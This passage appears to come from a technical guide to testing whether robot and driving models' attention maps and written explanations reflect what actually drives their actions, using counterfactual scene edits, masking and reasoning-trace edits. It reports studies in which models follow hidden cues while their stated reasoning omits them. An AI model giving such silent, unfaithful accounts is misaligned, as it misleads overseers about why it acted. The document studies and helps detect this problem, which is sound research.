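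Some patches also attract attention whatever the word is. *See What You Are Told* (2025) calls them visual attention sinks and finds them in fixed places, unrelated to the word. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found strong sinks in seven of ten vision-language models. Sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. If one patch of sky took half the weight in the word map above, the person's share would fall from 72% to about 37%, and the peak would be on the sky instead of the person.

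In four of the seven models, the researchers could stop the sinks from drawing attention by editing their key vectors, and accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The attention mostly moved to a text token that is itself a sink. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most heavily weighted patch was never on the object in question before the edit, but was 47% of the time afterwards. The other three models, all from the Gemma-4 family, use the information in their sinks, so a tester can't always discard the sinks.

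The result also depends on which layer the attention map comes from. According to *SAGE* (2026), attention in early and late layers tends to fall on the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the words. A simple control is to swap in the name of another object and see whether the map shifts.

### A driving system trained to match its attention

Kim and colleagues built an attention match into their driving system in 2018. Their controller divided each video frame into a 12 × 20 grid, weighted each region, and used the weighted sum to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. Image features reached the output only through this sum, so a region with no weight could hardly affect the prediction. Transformers lack that guarantee because their image patches exchange information in the early layers. By the time an action token attends to a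 patch of sky, that patch may carry information about a person elsewhere in the image.

They compared three explanation generators. The strongly aligned one received the image features as the controller had weighted them, so both used the same map. The weakly aligned one computed its own map, and training penalized any difference from the controller's:

L = λ Σ_t Σ_i α^c_{t,i} (log α^c_{t,i} − log α^g_{t,i})

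This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity as D above, summed over the video frames t and regions i. The superscripts c and g stand for controller and generator, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The third generator, the rationalizer, had its own map and no penalty.

Kim and colleagues collected the BDD-X dataset to train and test the generators. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos, with more than 77 hours of driving. Annotators described over 26,000 actions and gave a reason for each, such as "because it is about to merge with the busy highway".

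On CIDEr-D, which measures how closely the wording matches the annotators', the rationalizer scored 62.0, the strongly aligned generator 66.1 and the weakly aligned one 69.5. But the two aligned generators used a controller that had been pushed during training to concentrate on few regions, and the rationalizer did not. Without that pressure, they scored 62.2 and 64.2, so alignment alone contributed little. Three human judges rated 250 explanations from each generator. A majority accepted 66.0% from the weakly aligned generator, 64.0% from the rationalizer and 62.4% from the strongly aligned one. The gap between first and second is five explanations, which could easily be chance.

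These scores also don't test faithfulness, because the annotators' explanations were themselves rationalizations, as Kim and colleagues admit. A higher score means that the system's explanations sound more like an onlooker's, which the researchers describe as a gain in plausibility.

A match between the two attention maps is also not independent evidence if training enforced it. A generator trained to copy the controller's map will pass the comparison even if its sentence names something else. Kim and colleagues also knew that a heavily weighted region may have no effect on the controller. Earlier work had tested each region's influence and filtered out those with none, which shrank the highlighted area by about 60%, but Kim and colleagues left that step for the future.

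Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023) had trouble getting a similar model to work in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*. They trained it on the 70% of BDD-X available to them, and its explanations scored 0.33 out of 100 on BLEU, another measure of matching wording. Kim and colleagues had reported about 7, though with a different implementation of BLEU. On a second dataset, which drew on what London drivers said aloud while driving, the model scored 41, but that dataset uses only 34 different words, which makes high scores easier to get. Live commentary is better evidence of a human driver's reasons than an onlooker's guess, but it isn't evidence of the network's reasons.

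### Attention in current robot models

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the action maps of π0.5 and of OpenVLA, an open robot-arm model that produces movements token by token. The simulated tasks had two steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and the simulator supplied exact outlines of the objects and the robot.

π0.5 placed 63% of its attention on the robot and the task's objects taken together, and its peak fell there 63% of the time. For OpenVLA the figures were 59% and 96%, so the two scores rank the models differently. The combined outline makes both scores generous, because a map that rested entirely on the gripper would get 100%. The overlap with the objects alone was only 0.14 for π0.5 and 0.15 for OpenVLA, although the ceiling for small objects makes those figures hard to judge. Attention did follow the task, moving from the stove to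 the moka pot as the robot went from one step to the next.

A model may attend to the arm for good reason, since a robot has to know where its gripper is. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) describes another robot model whose action tokens attend more to the arm and gripper, while a separate token that carries context about the task attends more to the objects. In such a model, an object could guide the movement through the separate token even if it had little weight in the action tokens' attention map.

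Shi and colleagues then blocked attention by setting selected attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the model and its inputs unchanged. They ran 200 episodes for each condition. When they stopped π0.5's action tokens from attending to the image, success on the two-step tasks fell from 93.5% to 0%. Blocking attention to the instruction instead reduced success on those tasks to 39.0% but hardly changed it on three other sets of tasks. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 58.0% to 1.0% with attention to the image blocked, and to 0% with attention to the text blocked.

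Blocking shows that these models need the image to produce the right movement, which is causal evidence a map can't provide, but it doesn't show which object in the image they need. Shi and colleagues also caution against equating failures under blocking with failures that arise naturally in unfamiliar conditions.

### When the name finds the object and the arm does not

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more selective cuts to explain why robot arms often reach for an object's old location after someone has moved it. The researchers tested six models on five simulated tasks in which the instruction names an object to pick up. During training, each requested object had always stood in the same place. For the test, they swapped it with another object, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

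Five of the models never closed on the moved object, and in 796 of 800 episodes they went to its old location. π0.5 usually went there too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

A second test kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA nearly always moved to the location for the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. π0.5 and the related models π0 and π0-FAST mostly moved to where the newly named object had been during training. The instruction did affect their movements, but they used a location learned in training rather than finding the object in the image.

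In π0.5's word maps, the attention from an object's name in the instruction to the object itself was 6.4 times the image average across nine moved objects. It was only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named something else, so the map did respond to the name. The four other models measured had ratios between 0.8 and 1.5. π0.5 had therefore located the moved object, but its arm mostly went elsewhere.

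This could mean that the arm made no use of the location, or that something else overrode it. To find out which, the researchers cut two routes from the instruction to the movement. On the image route, the words influence the image patches, which influence the action tokens. On the direct route, the words influence the action tokens without passing through the image. The table gives the results for π0.5, in episodes out of 200. Its stricter count of reaches leaves out two tasks where the moved object happened to be in another object's training place. Task success includes those two tasks, so it can exceed the number of reaches.

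| Route cut | First closed on the moved object | First closed at the old place | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the image route eliminated every correct reach, so the location in the image was already guiding the arm in those 29 episodes. Cutting the direct route more than doubled correct reaches, so that route had been steering the arm back to the remembered place. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave similar results, with 35 correct reaches with no cut, none with the image route cut and 71 with the direct route cut. In π0, whose word map did not follow the object, the cuts produced almost no correct reaches.

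The action map alone would have shown only one of these two effects. Its attention to the moved object fell to 54% of the original level when the researchers cut the image route, as it should. But attention rose by only 4% when they cut the direct route, although far more reaches were now correct.

If π0.5 had said "I am reaching for the soup" while its arm moved to the butter in the soup's old place, a tester who scored only the word map would have accepted the account. The problem is worse when the soup hasn't moved, because the account then also fits the scene and the movement. With objects in their usual places, the arm still reached the right one in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct route and in 213 of 250 without the image route. Either route is usually enough on its own, so the movement is overdetermined, as in the case of the person and the painted line.

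The word map was still informative. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the two routes to correct the arm while it moved. At each step in which π0.5 refines noise into movement, they changed the adjustment v to

v + 5·v_image − v_direct

where the last two terms are the parts of v that disappear when the corresponding route is blocked. Over ten object tasks, the share of episodes with a correct reach rose from 22.0% to 52.6%. In a closer look at five of the objects, the correction helped with the four whose names picked them out in the word map. It did nothing for the barbecue sauce, whose name did not. So the word map gave a fair indication of which objects the network could locate, although not of where the arm would go.

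All of this took place in simulation with one type of arm. The two routes are also not completely separate, because the instruction tokens in π0.5 have already taken in some image information, which the direct route can then pass on. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), an earlier paper on the same family of models, reports a similar split without cutting anything. In some episodes, attention from a token for the user's own object stayed fairly steadily on that object while the robot still did the wrong thing.

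Timing also affects the scores. In π0.5, the word map stayed on distant objects, but the action map gave an object less weight the farther it was from the gripper. A low action score at the start of a reach is therefore only weak evidence against the robot's account, so a tester should score the whole movement.

### Comparing attention with removal

If attention showed what influences a movement, the objects with the most attention should be the ones whose removal changes the movement. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) tested this on more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes with PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. Each object has its own token, so researchers can easily remove an object and read how much attention it gets.

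They removed the objects one at a time and measured how much the planned speed and path changed. The relevance of an object was

R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, change in path / 1.5 m)

and an object counted as relevant if R exceeded 1. The two denominators are noise levels. PlanT's plan varies slightly when the same objects appear in a different order, and 99% of those variations were below these values.

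To predict which objects were relevant, they ranked the objects in each scene by attention and flagged all those above the first sharp drop. They tried three ways of combining the attention weights, and using only the last layer was the worst. The table shows the results of summing the weights across all layers and heads.

| Scene | Relevant object found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Flagged object was relevant, if only one was flagged |
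|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Even these figures overstate how well attention performs, because no single threshold for a sharp drop produces all of them. The first two columns use a lenient threshold, and the last column uses a strict one.

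On a simple road, PlanT's attention was nearly always on the object that mattered, mainly because it tended to be on the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned this from the rule-based driver it was trained to imitate, which adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front. The pattern fails when another vehicle matters more. In one intersection scene, PlanT's attention was on a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection, not on another that was crossing PlanT's path.

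The low figures in the last column may somewhat understate how well attention identifies relevant objects. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant, although a passenger would notice the difference. Removing one object at a time also misses overdetermination, as when either of two cars would be enough to make the planner brake. Neither problem explains why attention identified only about half of the relevant objects when there were two.

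### An older dispute about attention

Researchers who study text models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. It also found that the alternative weights did poorly on a diagnostic test, which suggested that the original weights had captured something useful.

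*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes setting aside the debate about attention and using input saliency methods, which are designed to measure how much each input matters to a prediction. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention explains what a model does. For robots, the experiments with cuts and removals now provide more direct evidence, and they support the sceptics on the narrower question of whether attention reveals causes.

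### How much weight to give a match

When both maps highlight the named object, the network has probably located it, and information about it was available for producing the movement. That makes the account more credible than if the word map had highlighted something else. But it doesn't establish that the object affected the movement, or that nothing else did. Nor does it show whether the sentence influenced the movement, since both maps can also highlight the person in the case shown in the common-cause diagram.

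A mismatch doesn't prove the account false either. The weight may fall on an attention sink or on the gripper, or the object may influence the action through other tokens. The tester should choose the layers and the score in advance, because 144 sets of weights and several possible scores would make it easy to find a match or a mismatch.

Attention maps are most useful for deciding what to test next. A street scene may contain dozens of objects, too many to remove in every combination. In the invented example, the painted line received 60% of the action map's weight, which is a good reason to test the robot on unpainted pavement.

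## Changing the scene and watching both action and account

To find out whether the person or the painted line stopped the delivery robot, a tester can take one of them away and run the robot again. The altered copy is called a counterfactual scene, and it tests the claim that the person made a difference. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent on the original scene and save its account, its action and the random seed.
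2. Find the object that the account gives as a reason. "A person stepped out" names one, but "the pavement is narrow" names nothing a tester could remove.
3. Make a copy of the scene without that object, in every camera view and every frame, and leave the instruction and everything else alone.
4. Rerun the agent from the start, so that it writes a new account and chooses a new action.
5. Record whether the action changed and whether the account still gives the object as a reason.

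Agents vary a little from run to run on an identical scene, so only a change larger than that variation counts. New wording is not enough, because a different seed alone often produces it, so step 5 concerns the object rather than the sentence.

### The four outcomes

| | The account drops the person | The account still cites the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot no longer stops** | The person mattered to both the stop and the words | The person mattered to the stop, but the words don't depend on seeing one |
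| **The robot still stops** | The person mattered to the words but wasn't needed for the stop | The person mattered to neither, or the edit failed |

If the robot drives on and writes "path clear", the original account has passed a serious test. The person was there and affected what the robot did. The result does not show whether the sentence itself affected the wheels, or whether something else was also needed.

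If we remove the person from the scene and the robot drives on while still writing that it is stopping for a person, its original account was true by luck. The robot writes the same sentence even when nobody is there, so the sentence deserves little trust the next time it appears.

The result is hardest to interpret when the robot still stops but now cites the painted line. Either the original account was wrong or the stop had more than one sufficient cause, and a single removal can't distinguish these cases. If the robot instead stops and writes "path clear", its account contradicts its action.

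The worst result for the robot is that it still stops and gives the same account after the person is removed from the image. This holds only if no trace of the person remains, since a shadow left on the pavement could explain both the stop and the account.

### Ways to take an object out

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Covering the object with a black or grey box | The box is a strange object in its own right, and its outline shows where the person was |
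| Blurring it | Rough shape and colour survive, so the network may still detect a person |
| Inpainting, which fills the area with realistic background | Shadows, reflections and glare can remain, and the fill can flicker between frames or contain something new |
| Deleting it in a simulator | The deletion is exact, but the images look unlike the real ones the agent learned from |
| Moving the physical object | The images are real, but light, timing and the robot's starting position shift too, and the object may still be in view |

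For driving, researchers now mostly prefer inpainting. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of boxes and blur because an unrealistic patch could itself change the planned path. The quality of the tool matters a good deal. Manalu and colleagues had five annotators rate three removal tools on a five-point scale for realism, complete removal, leftover visual effects and damage to the surroundings. ObjectClear, which also erases shadows and reflections outside the object's outline, averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers still had to check every edited scene, and they threw out cases such as one where the car was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained.

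In a simulator, removing a pedestrian can also change how other road users behave. The car in front may no longer brake, for example, and the agent may then react to that car. The tester has to decide whether to replay the other road users' original movements, which isolates the pedestrian's direct effect, or let them respond to the change.

The agent's own motion can also reveal the removed object. Suppose the delivery robot had already slowed to half speed when the tester's copy of the scene begins. The person is gone from the image, but the robot's recorded speed still shows the slowdown, and a network that relies on that record may keep braking. Manalu and colleagues left the motion history unchanged, as most such studies do. It is safer to start the copy before the robot first reacted.

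### The coupling study of October 2026

Manalu and colleagues ran the whole procedure on the driving models Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA. AutoVLA produces its words and movement tokens in sequence from a single network. The researchers spent most of their effort finding suitable scenes. A scene qualifies only if the model's reasoning names one physical object that an editor can remove. Most scenes in DriveLM, a widely used set of annotated city driving, contain no such object, so they used 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. Models cite different objects in the same scene, so each had its own set, with 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

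A detector located each object from the phrase in the reasoning, a segmentation model outlined it, and a tracking model followed the outline through the remaining frames. People corrected the outlines by hand. ObjectClear then removed the object from every view, and the model being tested wrote new reasoning and planned a new path.

The accounts did well, in that the new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present and relevant in any of the edited scenes. The paths were less reliable. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed almost the same. This result belongs in the lower left of the four-outcome table. Manalu and colleagues judged these results by inspection and don't report displacement figures or how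 often words and path disagreed, so their study doesn't provide the counts needed to fill in the table's four cells.

They do give numbers for a separate experiment, in which the scene stayed fixed and they edited the reasoning. It covered the same three models and ORION, and DriveLM could serve here too, with 799 scenes. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapped in the decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example from left to right), or negated it with a fixed template. For each edit T they calculated

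Δ_T = D(path after T, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)

where D is a distance between two paths. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so subtracting its effect removes the part of the response that any rewording would have caused. They used two versions of D. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between corresponding points, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the end points. Here neither is an error in the usual sense, since both paths come from the same model.

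The table gives Δ in metres of ADE. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model (dataset) | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
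| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with text that had the wrong meaning. Text giving the opposite decision affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to text with the wrong meaning than to missing text, and it was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning.

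Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest effect of a changed meaning on Alpamayo 1.5 is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison seems harsh, since without cameras the model can't see the lane, the kerb or any other car, and no single sentence should matter that much. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. The measure also leaves out direction, so it can't show that the car moved as the new text specified.

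A last comparison used no edits. When AutoVLA's reasoning stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The Alpamayo figures call for caution because the researchers took the side from the end point of the path, which can mislead on a bend, as in Yu and colleagues' trash-bin example. AutoVLA's reasoning and path nearly always agreed, yet changing the decision in the reasoning barely moved the path. The most likely explanation is that both have a common cause, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives along with the images.

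### Scoring every patch of the image

Removing the object that the account names can't reveal an influence the account leaves out. To find one, a tester needs to know which parts of the image affect the movement, whether or not the account mentions them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a map of these parts in *Embodied Interpretability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Unlike an attention map, it comes from interventions.

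Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) works by blurring random sets of patches and watching the action. For patch i it is

ISS_i = [1 / (N(1 − p))] · Σ_k (1 − m_ik) · ‖a_k − a*‖²

N is the number of random masks, and p is the probability that a mask leaves a given patch visible. The term m_ik is 1 if mask k leaves patch i visible and 0 if it blurs it. The action chosen with the full image is a*, and a_k is the action chosen under mask k. The score is therefore the average squared change in the action over the masks that hid patch i. (The paper's best setting is N = 100 and p = 0.3, but it describes p in one place as the chance of keeping a patch and in another as the chance of masking it.)

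A patch with no influence still gets a nonzero score, because each mask that hides it also hides other patches, some of which matter. The scores are therefore meaningful only for ranking patches. The squared change is also a poor measure when two different actions would be equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) condenses the map into one number:

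NMR = |H ∩ B| / |H|

H is the set of highest-scoring patches, usually the top 10%, and B is the set of patches irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The ratio is averaged over many images. If a robot closing a jar has an NMR of 0.3, 30% of the patches that most affect its movement are irrelevant to closing the jar.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. Across five seeds, the correlation between a task's NMR and its success rate was −0.77, so the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant patches. This doesn't show that NMR predicts success in new conditions. The correlation pools familiar tasks, where the robot succeeded 59% of the time, with new ones, where it succeeded 24% of the time, so a ratio that only separated the two groups would still correlate with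 success. The researchers also tried five cut-offs for H and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. A correlation within the new tasks alone would be better evidence.

A tester can use the map to check an account by replacing B with the patches covered by the objects that the account names, leaving out the robot's own arm, which few accounts would mention. Suppose H for the delivery robot contains five patches, one on the person and four on the painted line. An account that names only the person covers 20% of H, and the line is the obvious thing to remove next. The map still shows only what affects the movement. To learn what affects the words, the tester could use the same masks and measure the change in the probability of the word "person" instead of the change in the action.

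Computing a map from 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, while a single decision took 0.079 seconds, so the method is better suited to studying recordings than to live monitoring.

### Removing every object in turn

In Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, published in July 2026, Panda and colleagues work with whole objects instead of patches. They used an image generator to remove each detected object separately from 210 city scenes, which gave 3,062 pairs of images. They ran Alpamayo 1 on each pair, averaged several sampled paths per image, and measured the mean and final distances between the two average paths. They did not examine the model's explanations, but checking an explanation requires knowing which objects change the path, and this method can identify them.

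The differences between types of object look sensible. Removing a bus moved the path by an average of 0.66 metres, a traffic light 0.48, a person 0.46 and a car 0.35. Removing a red light had over three times the effect of removing a green one, among lights whose colour the researchers could determine. Part of the effect of removing buses could come from the editing, since a larger object leaves a larger area of background to invent.

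The rankings of individual objects were unstable. Over three runs with different seeds, fewer than 6% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and only 40% of those in the top three stayed there. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model draws on the whole scene rather than on single objects, but noise could explain some of these results at least as well. They also report that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, which is about what random shifts would produce.

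Their set-up may have added to the instability. Alpamayo normally receives images from several cameras and a short history of frames. Here it received one still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked. Manalu and colleagues found that blanking all the cameras shifts this model family's paths by over three metres. A ranking made under those conditions shouldn't be used to judge an account of why Alpamayo brakes on the road.

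### Asking about a change instead of making it

An easier approach leaves the images alone and asks the model what would happen if they were different. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 such questions about real driving scenes. It sorts visible objects into three groups. An active object affects the car now, so removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object does not affect the car now but could within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A distractor, such as a van parked well out of the way, meets neither condition.

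The distinction between active objects and distractors is useful for judging accounts, since an explanation can name something real and prominent that had no influence. The ten driving models were, on average, 6.8 percentage points more accurate on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors, because they tended to treat distractors as causes. For three general-purpose models, accuracy was 6.5 points higher on the distractor questions.

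Overall accuracy was low. The best of the 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, built on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%. A score below chance suggests that the model had trouble with the answer format as well as with reasoning about causes, and the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong.

The benchmark also contains 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, so a model that answers "yes, the car would stop" can also be tested on planning the stop. Many models kept the original path, swerved wildly or defaulted to stopping. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error on ordinary paths was −0.1. Chembu and colleagues take this to mean that language and planning are decoupled. With only 13 models, though, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5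 would fit the data.

More importantly, the correct answers describe the traffic scene, not the model being tested. Annotators, helped by a language model, decided what influenced the recorded car. A driving model could correctly answer that the pedestrian matters but then brake because of a shadow. Its answer would get full marks even though it misstated why the model braked. The benchmark's labels are best used to choose which objects to remove from the scene, to see whether the path changes without an active object and stays the same without a distractor.

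### Adding a cue and looking for it in the account

Removing part of the scene tests only the causes that an account mentions, so a tester can also add something that affects the action and check whether the account includes it. For example, a tester could tape a line across plain pavement where the delivery robot previously drove on. If the robot now stops and explains that it is being careful near a doorway, its account has left out the line that made it stop.

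The method comes from work on text models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biasing cues into questions, such as a pattern in the order of the answer options, and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged them. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the test to models that process images. They asked the models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added cues such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned the cues fairly often, but mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. The other models hardly ever mentioned either.

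How often a model omits a cue depends on how often it follows the cue in the first place:

silent rate = P(followed) × [1 − P(mentioned | followed)]

If a model ignores a cue, its failure to mention the cue is harmless. Among the 15 text models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), OLMo rarely acknowledged cues that arrived through a software tool, but it also rarely followed them. GPT-OSS often followed cues but rarely acknowledged them.

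The silent rate can also mislead when there are two cues. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 50 questions about the colours of shapes, all of which it answered correctly without cues. When marks on the image endorsed a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times, and 40 of those explanations omitted the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong colour, the model answered wrongly 49 times, but only 6 of those explanations mentioned neither cue. This lower silent rate overstates the gain in honesty, because most of the explanations mentioned only the written hint and 41 still omitted the marks. A tester should therefore score each cue separately.

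Asking a model to disclose cues doesn't remove their influence. On 40 of those questions, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues. Silent errors fell from six to none, while the number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

The closest equivalent for an embodied agent is in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, which altered the text inputs describing the car's own motion. One test mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but left the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every output the researchers inspected, the reasoning was still correct for the scene and supported the original direction. A second test added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's speed. Over 300 scenes, this moved the end of the planned path by an average of 5.89 metres, more than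 twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car.

A driver may properly use the car's recent motion, but an explanation is faulty if it mentions only traffic lights and lanes when the motion history decided the direction. Neither removing objects nor using a map of image patches would have exposed this fault, because no camera image contains that history.

For a robot arm, an obvious cue to add is an object from a task it has practised. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gave arms instructions that differed from the task they had practised in a scene. Their grasps clustered partly around the object from the practised task, although nobody had asked for it. A tester could place such an object on the table and see whether the arm's account ever mentions it. Foutter and colleagues also added cues when they painted hazards into street scenes, but a good driver should react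 to those hazards and mention them.

### A person and a red light

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a crossing where the light is red, and a person steps out in front of it. It stops and gives the person as its reason. A tester removes the person, and the robot still stops for the light. The tester then restores the person and turns the light green, and the robot still stops for the person. Removing either one alone doesn't change the action, so a test that relies on single removals would find no cause for the stop.

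Panda and colleagues suspect this problem in their own results, because a person on a crosswalk and two red lights are each a reason for a car to stop. The remedy is to change the possible causes together. Two causes, each present or absent, give four scenes to run, and the pattern of stops identifies the rule the robot is following.

| Scene | Either is enough | Only the person counts | Only the light counts | Both are needed |
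|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, red light | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Person, green light | stop | stop | go | go |
| No person, red light | stop | go | stop | go |
| No person, green light | go | go | go | go |

The account "I stopped because a person stepped out" is false if only the light made the robot stop. If either the light or the person is enough to stop it, the account is true but incomplete, and a listener might wrongly expect the robot to cross on red once the person has left. If both are needed, the account is incomplete in a different way. If the robot stops in all four scenes, the tester has missed a cause, perhaps the painted line. Turning the light green is better than erasing it, because a crossing with no light has different rules.

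Another remedy is to start with an empty scene and add one object at a time. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) does this in a simulator with Autoware, an open driving system that doesn't produce explanations in words. In its example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either one changes nothing, but adding either one alone to an empty junction makes the car wait. However, adding objects one at a time can miss causes that removal would reveal, because some objects stop the robot only in combination. If two parked bicycles together leave too narrow a gap, for example, adding either one alone has no effect.

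Testing every combination of objects soon becomes impractical, since ten objects give 1,024 scenes. Testing the full scene, the empty scene, each object removed from the full scene and each object added to the empty one takes only 22. The removals identify every object that was necessary, and the additions identify every object that is enough alone. These tests can miss a group of objects that produces the action only in combination, if something else in the scene could also produce it. To find such a group, the tester needs some idea of which objects to remove or add together.

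Random masks of the kind used for ISS hide several things at once, so they can detect two sufficient causes without a separate test for pairs. Suppose a mask hides each patch with probability 0.3, the person and the red light cover one patch each, and the action changes only when both are hidden. The action then changes for 30% of the masks that hide the person but only 9% of those that hide a given irrelevant patch, so both causes stand out. This advantage shrinks quickly for larger objects. If the two together cover six patches, fewer than one mask in a thousand hides all six, and a map made from 100 masks would probably miss both causes unless hiding part of each was enough to change the action.

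Even testing the robot in all four scenes can't always establish what happened on a particular occasion. Either the light or the person may be enough to make the robot brake, but on that occasion it may have begun braking for the light two seconds before the person came out of the doorway. The wheel log and the video can settle this, because a person who was not yet in view cannot have started the braking.

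## Replacing the written reasoning and watching the action

To test whether the delivery robot's written reasoning affects its movement, a tester changes only the reasoning trace, for example from "person ahead, stop" to "path clear, continue", and keeps the camera images and instruction the same. This test applies the interventional definition of faithfulness. Removing a person from the scene can't show whether the reasoning had any effect.

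The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent and save its trace, its action and the random seed.
2. Feed the saved trace back in by the route that the new text will take, and confirm that the action stays the same.
3. Substitute the new text and recompute everything the network derived from the old one.
4. Let the network choose an action with the same seed.
5. Compare the two actions, and check whether the change goes in the direction that the new text calls for.

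Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A transformer stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed, and the part that produces the movement reads them. Editing only the displayed text would leave the keys and values of the original reasoning in place.

### What each edit isolates

| Edit | The delivery robot's new trace | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no text | Whether the movement needs any text at all |
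| Repeated token | "ahead ahead ahead ahead" | The effect of length and of one token, without meaning |
| Shuffled words | "stop ahead person" | The effect of the particular words, without grammar |
| Object-name swap | "bicycle ahead, stop" | The effect of which object the trace names |
| Contradiction | "person ahead, continue" | The effect of the stated decision |
| Transplant | a whole trace from another scene | The effect of a complete, fluent trace that the model itself wrote |

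No single edit can show whether the content of a trace affects the action. A network that always had a trace in training may behave oddly without one, so deleting the trace can change the action even if its content never mattered. Shuffling, on the other hand, can miss a real influence. The shuffled trace above still contains "stop", and a network that picks out key words would respond to it sensibly. If shuffling doesn't change the action, the tester also needs to try a contradictory trace to find out whether the key words have any influence.

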